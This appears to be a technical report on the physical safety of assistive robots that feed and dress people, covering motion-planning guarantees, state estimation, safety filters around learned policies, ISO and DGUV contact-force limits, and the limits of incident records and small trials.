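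The controls can fail at the same moment, because both men operated them by mouth and also needed their mouths to eat. The man who used voice commands could not give one while chewing, and when he mentioned a number in conversation, his phone registered it as a command. The community researcher's joystick registers a click when he sucks air through a straw, which is a choking hazard when he has food in his mouth. To reach the joystick after a bite, he had to move his head around the fork. The emergency stop was a separate button that someone had to be able to reach.

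All six people could also operate a phone or tablet, understand what the robot was doing and decide what they wanted. A person who lacks any of these abilities would need a caregiver to watch the robot, which would remove much of the independence it is meant to provide. Controlling the robot required attention that kept the community researcher from working while he ate. After a hundred uneventful meals, anyone might naturally stop watching so closely.

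A learned policy would probably make the user's job harder. Nanavati and colleagues had the fork travel to and from the mouth in a straight line so that people could tell where it was going, and their software could reject a bad plan before the arm moved. A policy like those trained in *Assistive Gym* chooses one small movement at a time, so there is no complete path for software to check or a screen to show in advance. A mistake may not be apparent until the arm moves.

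## Mathematical guarantees about human movement

A mathematical guarantee is meant to rule out certain failures before the robot moves, whereas a stop button helps only after the person has noticed that something is wrong. The guarantee is always that the robot cannot enter a specified unsafe state as long as the person's movements stay within a specified set. For example, it might rule out a moving gripper touching the person's face as long as their hand moves slower than 2 metres per second. If the hand moves faster, the guarantee no longer applies.

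Some guarantees hold with certainty, and others hold with a stated probability, which can apply to a single step or to a whole session. If a robot making ten decisions per second has a 99% chance of being safe at each step, and the steps are independent, it has only about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps, or 20 seconds, without a failure.

### Reachable sets and the distance to keep

A body part's reachable set contains every position it could occupy after time t, given its starting position and the limits on its movement. If engineers know only the arm's length and that the hand never moves faster than v, the hand's reachable set is the part of a ball of radius v × t around its starting position that the arm can reach.

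A robot that must never be moving when it touches the hand has to start braking while the hand is still far enough away:

distance = hand speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's travel before it stops + margin

Suppose a robot moving at 25 centimetres per second needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.2 seconds to brake to a stop at a constant rate. It travels 2.5 centimetres before braking and another 2.5 while braking. The example uses a margin of 20 centimetres to cover errors in sensing and in the robot's own movement. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) tests margins of 20 and 50 centimetres. The hand speeds are averages for three of the arm swings in the dressing trials.

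| Hand speed | Hand's travel in 0.3 seconds | Distance to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm per second | 2.4 cm | 27 cm |
| 32 cm per second | 9.6 cm | 35 cm |
| 200 cm per second | 60 cm | 85 cm |

A guarantee must be based on the highest speed, not the average. In a smooth back-and-forth swing, the peak is about 1.6 times the average, which raises the last distance to about 1.2 metres. Even then, the robot is only certain to have stopped before the hand arrives, and the person can still hit its stationary arm.

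### Why a cautious robot freezes

A robot that kept any of these distances could not dress or feed anyone, because the gripper has to hold a sleeve within centimetres of the arm and the fork has to enter the mouth.

Planning further ahead makes the problem worse because the reachable set keeps growing. At 32 centimetres per second, a hand could be anywhere within 32 centimetres after one second and within 64 after two. A planner that has to avoid all those positions may find no path, so the robot stands still, which is known as the freezing robot problem. Li, Figueroa and colleagues developed a planner to prevent it during dressing in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (2021). They credit the term to Trautman and Krause, who described the problem in 2010.

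Better predictions can help if the robot has room to go around the person. In one experiment in *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation*, a planner that accounted for the probability of different human positions succeeded in 93% of trials, compared with 86% for a version that did not. Its paths were slightly longer, but it took about the same time. A dressing robot can't go around the person's arm, because it has to reach that arm to dress it.

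### A planner that allows gentle contact

Li and colleagues changed the definition of safety. Their robot may move if it either avoids contact or makes sure that any contact has a low impact. It plans as follows:

1. **Learn how the hand moves.** The model predicts the hand's next position from its present position p_H and the position of the gripper, p_R. The hand moves from p_H to p_H + g(p_H, p_R), where g is an unknown function. The robot estimates g with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples and also gives an uncertainty σ, which is larger where there are few examples nearby.
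2. **Keep every plausible model.** The true movement should lie within βσ of the predicted one, where β sets the width of the band. The robot doesn't pick a single best guess. Every movement function that stays inside the band remains a candidate.
3. **Project the band forward.** For each of the next few steps, the program calculates one ellipsoid that should contain the hand's position and another that should contain its velocity.
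4. **Find a safe plan.** The plan must be safe for every position and velocity in those ellipsoids, and must end with the robot at rest.
5. **Take one step and repeat.** The robot carries out the first action, observes the hand, updates the model and plans again. If it finds no safe plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which ends in a stop.

The last step matters most for the proof because it ensures that the robot always has a plan that ends with it stopped. If the assumptions hold, the person stays safe with the stated probability for the whole session, however long it lasts.

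To decide whether a contact would be gentle, the planner calculates the impact potential:

Ω = (e + 1) × |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and the hand, m_R and m_H are their masses, and e is how much they bounce apart, from 0 for no bounce to 1 for a perfect bounce. The plan must keep Ω below a chosen limit wherever contact is possible.

Suppose that the robot and the arm each have an effective mass of 4 kilograms and e is 0.5. Then Ω is 3 times the difference in their velocities in metres per second. At a difference of 10 centimetres per second, Ω is 0.3. The limit in the dressing test was 1, which under these assumptions allows a difference of 33 centimetres per second. A robot may move fairly fast if the arm is moving the same way, because the difference is then smaller.

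Li and colleagues call Ω a force, but the formula gives an impulse, which is force multiplied by time. An impulse of 1 newton-second means an average force of 10 N if the contact lasts a tenth of a second, and 100 N if it lasts a hundredth. The same Ω can therefore describe a soft push or a sharp knock, depending on how much the padding prolongs the contact. The formula also doesn't distinguish between contact with a forearm and contact with an eye.

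The definition does not favour avoidance over gentle contact either. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier definition allowed contact only when it was necessary or unavoidable. Their robot may brush against someone just because that path is shorter, which some people would probably mind.

### One centimetre of room

In the dressing test, a robot pulled a sleeveless jacket up a person's arm, starting with the fist already through the armhole. To represent the size of the armhole, the planner had to keep the gripper within a set distance of the arm. Li and colleagues compared their planner with an otherwise identical one that had to avoid all contact.

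| Gripper's greatest distance from the arm | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 cm | Planner that allows gentle contact much faster |
| 8.5 cm | Planner that allows gentle contact much faster |
| 9 cm | Similar speed |

*Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human* (Li, 2025), an MIT doctoral thesis, reports a time of 25 seconds when gentle contact was allowed, 78% less than with strict avoidance. The stricter planner must therefore have taken almost two minutes. It often froze and waited for more observations to reduce its uncertainty.

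The amount of free space around the arm could explain the results in the table. If the predicted region around the arm extends 8.7 centimetres (an invented value), a gripper that must stay within 8 centimetres of the arm cannot avoid risking contact. If the limit is 9 centimetres, both planners can use a narrow strip of free space. Allowing contact therefore helped only when there was almost no room, which is common in dressing.

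The evidence is limited because the published plots show only one run for each planner and armhole size. A more extensive experiment simulated a robot trying to reach a goal near a moving person, with 15 kinds of human behaviour and 30 trials per condition. The planner needed the fewest steps with the higher of two impact limits and the most when it had to avoid all contact. Both experiments were designed to measure efficiency, so they provide little evidence about rare injuries.

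The probability guaranteed by Li and colleagues' proof also does not apply to the robot that dressed the person. The proof requires a value of β calculated from the complexity of the movement and the amount of data. That value makes the robot very cautious, so they set β to 2 instead, a reasonable engineering choice that earlier studies had also made.

### A box around the hidden elbow

The planner needs the arm's position, but a long sleeve hides the elbow. Li's thesis presents an estimator that outputs a region meant to contain the elbow, rather than a single point estimate. The region is a zonotope, a flat-faced solid, similar to a box, whose opposite sides match.

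The estimator updates the box in three phases. The example tracks only the elbow's height, with invented numbers:

1. **Prediction.** The elbow was between 90 and 94 centimetres above the floor. The learned movement model allows a change of up to 3 centimetres in either direction, so it must now be between 87 and 97.
2. **Measurement.** The force at the gripper is consistent with a height between 93 and 101 centimetres.
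3. **Correction.** Only heights from 93 to 97 centimetres fit both, so this becomes the new estimate.

Force can reveal something about a hidden arm because the sleeve connects the arm to the gripper. Li models the fabric as an elastic tether. A strong pull suggests that the part of the arm inside the shoulder opening is lagging behind the gripper, while a weak pull suggests that the garment is following the arm loosely. A second learned model relates this force to the elbow's position.

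Li tested the estimator on 40 recordings of a robot pulling a long-sleeved jacket onto a person's arm. A motion-capture system recorded the true position of the elbow. Li compared the estimator with three established ones that use the same kind of learned models, including the extended Kalman filter and particle filter shown in the table. All three normally give a best guess with a spread, which Li converted into regions that should contain the elbow 95% of the time.

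| Arm at the start | Set-based estimator | Extended Kalman filter | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent | 88% | 83% | 73% |
| Lowered | 97% | 94% | 70% |
| Straight | 92% | 88% | 62% |

The percentages show how often the elbow was inside the region. The set-based estimator averaged 92%, the figure that Li reports, and its regions were clearly smaller than the Kalman filter's. The particle filter had the smallest regions but missed the elbow most often, and it took 13 to 30 seconds per step, far too slow for dressing.

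The thesis's introduction describes the boxes as about 9 centimetres on each side, but in the detailed results that is the average radius, or half the width of a box. The sides are therefore probably about 18 centimetres. A box of that size has eight times the volume of a 9-centimetre box and could contain much of the upper arm's thickness as well as the elbow.

In the other 8% of time steps, the elbow was outside the box. A planner that relied on the box would then treat the elbow's actual position as free space and might pull the sleeve into it. The estimator gives no warning, because a box that misses the elbow looks like any other. The elbow may sometimes have been only just outside, as the centre of the box was typically off by 2 to 5 centimetres in each direction, but the results do not show how far outside it was or how long it stayed there.

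The proof concerns whole runs, with the elbow inside the box at every step, but the 92% counts single steps. Depending on how the misses were distributed, the share of runs without any could be anywhere from none to 92%, assuming runs of equal length. A box that must contain the elbow throughout 95% of runs should contain it in at least about 95% of steps, so if Li aimed for the same 95% as in the comparison, the results for bent and straight arms fall short. In that case, either an assumption failed or the settings were too optimistic.

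### Calibrated predictions

A prediction is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a robot predicts regions that each have a 95% chance of containing a person's elbow, about 95% of those regions should contain it. The regions must also be small enough to be useful, since a box as large as the room would always contain the elbow but wouldn't help the robot locate it.

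In Li's other experiment, a simulated pendulum task, the extended Kalman filter was badly calibrated. Its 95% regions contained the true state at most 5% of the time, even when the training data covered the test conditions. The regions were small enough for a planner to use easily, but a planner that relied on them would nearly always have been wrong. The set-based estimator's regions contained the true state 83% to 92% of the time, but its estimate of the angle extended more than 40 degrees to either side.

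A predictor that is calibrated on average can also fail during the movements that matter most. Suppose a person sits calmly for 95% of a session and has spasms for the other 5%. A predictor that is always right during the calm periods and always wrong during the spasms is perfectly calibrated at 95%. To detect this failure, engineers would have to test the predictor separately on recordings of spasms.

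### Safety as a game

A safety filter is a separate controller that overrides a policy's action when it could lead to a state defined as unsafe. Bajcsy, in *Safety and Uncertainty*, a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, builds one from four ingredients:

- the state x, such as the positions and speeds of robot and person;
- the dynamics, which determine the next state from the present one and what both sides do;
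- a set D of things the opponent can do, where the opponent may be another person, an outside force or friction that is hard to model;
- a failure set, which contains the states that must never occur.

A function ℓ(x) measures how far a state is from failure, and is zero or negative inside the failure set. The filter then treats safety as a game in which the robot tries to stay away from failure and the opponent tries to cause it. The value of a state is

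V(x) = max_π_u min_π_d min_t ℓ(x_t)

where π_u is the robot's strategy, π_d is the opponent's and t is any future time. In words, V is the closest the system will ever come to failure if the robot makes its best moves and the opponent makes its worst. If V is positive, the robot has a way to stay safe whatever the opponent does within D.

As an example with invented numbers, a robot holds a fork in front of someone's face, and failure means that the two touch before the person is ready. The robot can pull back at 30 centimetres per second. In the worst case, a spasm throws the head forward at 50 centimetres per second for 0.4 seconds. The gap then closes at 20 centimetres per second and shrinks by 8 centimetres, so

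V = gap − 8 centimetres

The fork is safe at 10 centimetres but not at 7. A filter based on this value would never let the fork come closer than 8 centimetres, so the game has again produced a freezing robot, which cannot feed anyone.

Engineers can limit the game by removing unlikely movements from D. If they remove head speeds above 30 centimetres per second because these are very unlikely under a model of the person, the robot can always retreat as fast as the head approaches in any remaining movement. V then equals the gap, and the robot can bring the fork right up to the lips. But the guarantee no longer covers the spasm, which is just as dangerous as before.

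This limit is still sensible for someone who has never had a spasm, since a robot that prepares for every physically possible movement is useless, but it would be reckless for someone who has spasms daily. The set D should therefore depend on the user, and the probabilities behind it should be calibrated for that user. RIGID's reference set of normal movements has the same problem.

### Putting a filter around a learned policy

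The filter needs only the current state and the policy's proposed action, so engineers can put it around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning without changing the network. Bajcsy describes two main versions of the filter.

The first lets the learned policy act freely while V is well above zero and switches to a safety controller near the boundary. In the fork example, the policy would feed the person until the gap shrank to about 8 centimetres, and then the safety controller would suddenly pull the fork back.

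The second changes the action as little as possible. If the policy proposes a_nom, the filter chooses the action a that

minimises ‖a − a_nom‖² subject to Q(x, a) ≥ αV(x)

where Q(x, a) is the value after taking action a, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how fast the value may fall. With α = 0.9, a value of 10 centimetres may drop to 9 in one step, then to 8.1, so the robot slows down gradually as it gets close. With α = 0, the filter does nothing until the last moment.

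If a policy from *Assistive Gym* swings the robot's forearm towards a person's shoulder while scratching an itch, the filter would let most of the policy's actions through and reduce the ones that bring the forearm too close. This could prevent some failures that the reward barely penalised. But the filter cannot make the policy good at its task. If the policy keeps directing the robot towards a blocked position, the robot will hover at the boundary without making progress. The filter may also take the robot into states that were absent from the policy's training, unless the filter was active then too.

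Calculating V is the hard part, because exact methods divide the state space into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bajcsy's introductory example has four state variables (two for position, one each for speed and heading), so a grid with 50 values for each has about 6 million cells. A seven-jointed arm has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so the same resolution requires about 6 × 10²³ cells, not counting variables for the person. For larger problems, engineers can approximate V by adversarial reinforcement learning or with a neural network trained on the equations of the game. These methods make a filter feasible for a care robot but weaken the guarantee, because the learned V can be wrong in states that training rarely reached.

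The failure set may also be incomplete. Bajcsy points out that most filters avoid only other agents or obstacles that are easy to detect. Bajcsy also describes a system by Santos and colleagues that lets people add to the failure set in ordinary language. Someone tells the robot to avoid a coffee spill, an image-recognition model finds the spill, and the program updates the filter while the robot is running. Someone receiving care could perhaps tell the robot to avoid a sore shoulder in the same way, but the model would have to keep finding the shoulder under a jacket.

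Another of Bajcsy's examples applies the filter to goals instead of actions. If the learned policy probably cannot reach the requested object safely, the robot suggests a similar object that it can reach. In care, a robot that offers to dress the other arm first might be more useful than one that stops without explanation.

### Spasms

A distance based on the person's maximum speed covers spasms if the maximum is high enough, but the robot would then have to stay as far away as the table above shows. The other methods depend on a learned model of movement, which spasms are unlikely to fit.

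Li and colleagues exclude arbitrary human movement from their proof. They note that people can move about ten times as fast as robots and can hit a robot with any amount of force. Their model also assumes that movement is smooth and deterministic, so the same positions of hand and gripper always lead to the same next movement. A spasm breaks this assumption because an arm that has often rested calmly in one position may suddenly jerk away from it. The thesis suggests that random movement would be fairly easy to add, but only if the robot still has a stop that always keeps the person safe.

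The way the model learns makes this worse, because in a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the uncertainty at a point depends on where earlier observations were made, not on what they showed. Li's experiments updated the predictions between steps but left these settings unchanged. If the model starts with σ = 5 centimetres and the measurement noise is 1 centimetre, one observation at the same positions reduces σ to about 1 centimetre. With β = 2, the band shrinks from 10 centimetres on either side to 2. A violent spasm would shift the centre of the prediction, but the band would shrink by the same amount as after a gentle movement, even though a person watching the spasm would become less sure of what to expect.

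The first observations contained no spasms either. They were 16 data points from two occasions when the person put on the jacket without help while the robot stayed still.

A possible remedy is to widen the band whenever the person moves outside it. The robot would then become more careful after the first spasm, but this would not protect the person during that spasm.

### Hidden joints

The planner assumes that the robot can measure the hand directly, that the shoulder stays in one known place and that the elbow never bends. It therefore represents the arm as a straight line from hand to shoulder. Lowering a straight arm fits these assumptions, but scratching one's head bends the elbow and leaning forward moves the shoulder.

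Li's estimator drops the assumption about the elbow but still needs the hand and shoulder positions as inputs. It also ran on recordings, so its estimates never guided a robot's movements.

The two methods seem hard to combine. The boxes extend about 9 centimetres from their centre in each direction, and in the tightest dressing test the gripper had to stay within 8 centimetres of the arm. The comparison is rough because the garments were different, but it suggests that a robot using this estimator could rarely guarantee that it would avoid the elbow and would have to rely almost entirely on gentle contact.

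A safety filter has the same difficulty, since V(x) is only useful if the robot knows x. The filter could cautiously require V to be positive for every elbow position in the box, but it would still fail whenever the elbow was outside the box.

### Soft cloth

The impact formula models a brief collision between two solid masses, so it leaves out the pull of a tight sleeve. Suppose a sleeve is caught under the elbow while the gripper and the arm move apart at 5 centimetres per second, and its pull grows by 2 N for every centimetre they separate. After two seconds, the sleeve is pulling with 20 N. With the masses from the earlier example, the impact potential is still 0.15, far below the limit of 1, so the planner would classify the movement as safe.

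Cloth also undermines the emergency stop that the proof depends on. Li and colleagues assume that if the person is safe once the robot is at rest, they will stay safe. That assumption fails in the case Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warned about, where a stopped gripper keeps hold of the garment. A stop that releases the garment, or lets the gripper follow the arm, would fit the assumption better. The planner also allows other kinds of recovery as long as they always keep the person safe, but someone would have to prove that they do so with a sleeve around a moving arm.

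The estimator depends on cloth differently because it infers the elbow's position from the pull of the sleeve. A snag or a stiffer fabric could therefore produce a misleading force. Li smooths the force signal to remove noise. The method also relies on the robot moving slowly and the garment being light, so that nearly all of the measured force comes from contact with the arm. The estimator would need to correct for the weight and momentum of a heavy winter coat.

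Engineers could include excessive fabric tension in a filter's failure set, for example by defining ℓ as the force threshold minus the current force. The filter would then have to predict how the tension changes as both the robot and the person move. The force filter tested on moving arms had trouble with this prediction, and a proof based on such predictions would be no more reliable than they are.

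## Force limits in safety standards, and incident records

A force threshold or safety filter needs a numerical limit, and researchers have mostly chosen their own. In dressing alone, the limits range from 18 N (Hao and colleagues) to 120 N (*Dressing in Motion*). A manufacturer would look for a limit in a safety standard, but the most detailed limits come from factory-robot standards, which exclude care.

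### Which rules cover a care robot

The closest match is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), which sets safety requirements for personal care robots. It defines these as robots that directly improve people's quality of life, through physical contact if necessary. A robot that feeds or dresses someone seems to fit, but the standard excludes medical devices, and EU law counts a product as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to compensate for a disability. The same arm could therefore fall under ISO 13482 when sold as a household aid but outside it when sold to people with spinal cord injuries.

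The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, though ISO had marked it for revision. Its successor, ISO's *Robotics*, will cover service robots in general and will also exclude medical applications. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026. A webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition, so the new standard may be published soon or may have been published since.

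ISO/TS 15066 covers factory robots that share a workspace with people. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) limits it to industrial robots but notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. Most of its requirements are now in ISO 10218-2. That standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), puts the limits for contact with the body in an informative annex, so they are guidance, not requirements. It protects working adults and expressly excludes healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments and household products.

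In the EU, robots that are not medical devices generally fall under machinery law. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, explains what the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) requires of robots that work beside people, including a risk assessment, a declaration of conformity and a CE mark. An arm on its own counts as partly completed machinery. The complete machine includes the tool and everything else involved in the task, so an arm's good safety record does not show that it is safe with a fork attached.

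The EU adopted Regulation 2023/1230 to replace the Machinery Directive from January 2027. As adopted, it requires an outside body to assess machinery in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. A feeding robot might not fall into that category if a learned policy moves the fork but a separate conventional system stops it when the force is too high. Medical devices have had to meet a different regulation, 2017/745, since May 2021.

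### Where the contact limits come from

DGUV's guide contains the limits that ISO adopted in ISO/TS 15066. They cover 29 points on the body, grouped into regions. Each region has a force limit and each point has a pressure limit, and a robot must stay within both.

| Body region | Force when clamped | Pressure when clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² |
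| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 190–220 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 180–190 N/cm² |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

These values apply when the robot traps a body part against something. In a brief collision where the person can move away, the limits double, except those for the head and face.

The pressure limits in the table come from an experiment in which 100 people reported when pressure became painful. Each limit is the third quartile of the reported thresholds, so about three quarters of the group would have felt some pain at the permitted pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to be too low to cause even minor injury.

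Force matters most for blunt surfaces and pressure for sharper ones. If the tips of a fork touch a cheek over a total area of 0.02 cm², they reach the pressure limit of 110 N/cm² at 2.2 N, about a thirtieth of the force limit for the face. By this measure, Shaikewitz and colleagues' software stop at 3 N would come too late, while the 1 N limit of Nanavati and colleagues would be low enough. This example goes beyond the data, because pain depends on the size of the contact as well as the pressure. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, tested contact surfaces as small as 7 by 7 millimetres, far larger than the tip of a tine.

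Other measurements give different limits. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) slowly pressed a probe against the same number of body sites in 40 men. The average force at which pain began ranged from 23.7 N to 106.9 N, depending on the site. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), an impact study of 37 people, found that results vary considerably between studies because the contact conditions differ. A draft ISO report on contact with machinery, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, sets much stricter limits than the table. It limits lasting contact to 22 N for one group of contacts and 43 N for another, and excludes contact above the shoulders.

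### Why 18 N is hard to compare with 150 N

The dressing trials appear very cautious by comparison. Their 18 N stopping limit is about an eighth of the 150 N that the table allows on the upper arm. Even the 120 N limit in *Dressing in Motion* is below the table's limit.

The contact limits and the 18 N in the dressing trials measure different forces. The limits apply to a hard object pressing into flesh, and engineers check them by driving the robot against an instrument containing a spring. For the upper arm, DGUV specifies a spring that compresses by 1 millimetre for every 30 N. The 18 N is the force at the gripper, which reaches the person through cloth. A caught sleeve can drag on the skin and twist the arm, and the spring test doesn't measure either effect.

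If a sleeve pulls with 18 N at right angles to a straight arm, 60 centimetres from the shoulder, it produces a torque of 18 × 0.6 = 10.8 newton-metres at the shoulder. The weight of a 3.5-kilogram arm held out horizontally, with its centre of mass 30 centimetres from the shoulder, produces about 10.3. The pull could double the effort of holding the arm up, or bend a stiff shoulder further than it should go. This is tiring for a healthy volunteer, but it could harm someone with a weak or partly dislocated shoulder, even though the force is far below any limit in the table.

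ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft of the new ISO 13482, has a clause on joint injuries from assistance that exceeds a person's range of motion. The clause is in the chapter on wearable robots, such as powered suits, but a dressing robot can cause the same injury even though it isn't worn.

### Pain as a stand-in for injury

Researchers cannot injure volunteers to find out how much force is safe, so they measure pain. For *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men on the stated assumption that pain begins at a lower load than mild injury does. This assumption is reasonable for healthy adults, but much less so for many people who need help with dressing or eating.

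Fragile skin can tear under friction that a younger person would hardly notice. Injury may then begin at a force only slightly above the one that causes pain, or even below it. None of the tests described here measured this kind of friction.

Reduced sensation is a more basic problem for limits based on pain, because a person who can't feel pressure on an arm has no pain threshold there, however easily the arm is injured. That person also loses the chance to pull away or tell someone that a sleeve is hurting them. Adding people with reduced sensation to the experiments would make the calculated limit less protective, because their high thresholds would raise it. Han and colleagues excluded anyone with diabetes, a disease of the nervous system or muscles and joints, sensory abnormalities or a bruise at the test site. This makes sense in an experiment that deliberately causes pain, but it leaves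 out many likely users of a care robot. Participants were also aged 20 to 29, well rested and recently fed.

Han and colleagues consider the limits too restrictive for factories and wanted to loosen them, so they also measured the greatest pain people could bear. A factory worker might accept an occasional hard knock so that the robot can work faster, but it is hard to see why someone should accept one every morning while a robot dresses them.

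For the face, the table is based on a single point, the chewing muscle in the cheek. It has no values for the lips, gums or tongue, which a feeding robot touches with every bite. Under DGUV's guide, designers are to prevent contact with the head through the layout of the workplace, and contact with the eyes and larynx is ruled out under all circumstances. A feeding robot has to touch the head, so it cannot follow the first rule. The 65 N limit is therefore no basis for deciding how hard a fork may press inside a mouth. The very low thresholds that feeding researchers chose themselves are a better starting point.

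The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 warns that no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed at the time. It requires manufacturers who borrow numbers from elsewhere to validate that those numbers are appropriate. A manufacturer that copied 150 N from a factory table into the risk assessment of a robot for 85-year-olds would need further evidence to meet that requirement.

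### Foreseeable movement and learned control

ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to look for hazards in each design, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It specifically lists users' differing physical conditions, unexpected movements by people and wrong decisions by the robot. Its example of an unexpected movement is someone jumping in front of the robot, which suggests that the standard was written mainly with robots that drive around in mind. But the wording is broad enough to cover a spasm, a cough or an arm that drops from fatigue.

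Robots had trouble with spasms and lowered arms in the published feeding and dressing trials, so a manufacturer could hardly call these movements unforeseeable and would find it harder to justify leaving them out of a safety assessment.

The manufacturer must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both the 2014 edition and the 2024 draft have a clause on autonomous decisions and a chapter on verification and validation, but neither they nor ISO 10218-2 have a heading on machine learning. This requirement to show acceptable risk clearly applies to a learned policy, but it probably leaves the manufacturer to decide which simulated partners, searches or human trials are sufficient evidence.

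DGUV's guide for factory robots offers a partial workaround for this problem. When engineers measure contact forces, they must switch off any force or speed limit that is not an official safety function, or else assume the worst case. Safety functions must meet a set level of reliability and be designed so that a single fault does not disable the protection.

Applied to care, this would mean ignoring how gently a policy usually presses. Suppose a trained robot rarely exceeds 5 N, but its certified force monitor stops it only at 60 N. Engineers would have to assess it as a robot that can press with 60 N. This seems right for a neural network whose behaviour with an unfamiliar person is hard to predict, and it does not require anyone to interpret the network. But it covers only hazards that a simple monitor can detect. A force limit at the gripper would not detect that the robot was bending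 an elbow the wrong way, and stopping would not free someone from a tight sleeve. DGUV also requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes, but many users of a dressing robot could not reach or press such a switch.

The guide also calls for new measurements after the program changes. If a care robot keeps learning from its user, every policy update is arguably such a change. Repeating a full assessment each time would be impractical, so manufacturers would have a strong reason to freeze the policy before sale or to keep the certified limits entirely separate from it.

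### What incident records can reveal

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. It would be hard to establish from these reports whether a robot running a learned policy has ever injured someone it was assisting, and an empty search result would be weak evidence that such policies are safe.

The robots in the feeding and dressing trials were research prototypes. Problems in a supervised study are normally reported to the researchers and their ethics board, so they may never appear in a database of products on the market. Once a device is on the market, manufacturers and institutions such as hospitals and nursing homes must report serious events, but people using it at home report voluntarily. A bruise from a tight sleeve may seem too minor to report, and someone with reduced sensation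 may not know what caused it.

Reports also need enough detail to identify the cause of an incident. "The arm struck the user's face" could describe a learned policy that reacted badly to a cough, a fixed path with the wrong end point, or a loose bracket. Investigators would need the software version and a recording of the robot's sensor data to tell these apart. Calculating an injury rate also requires knowing how often people use the device, since ten reports could come from a thousand meals or ten million.

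The published trials are too small to fill this gap. Hao and colleagues ran 456 dressing trials with people across two studies. A common rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Even if none of the 456 trials caused an injury, the limit would therefore be about one injury in 150 trials. At that rate, a person whom the robot helps into two sleeves a day would be injured nearly five times a year.

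Even that calculation is too optimistic, because the 456 trials involved only 20 people, all under 40, with researchers present. It would take about 30,000 trials without an injury to show that putting on a sleeve injures someone less than once in 10,000 times, and the participants would have to include people with frail skin, stiff joints and spasms.
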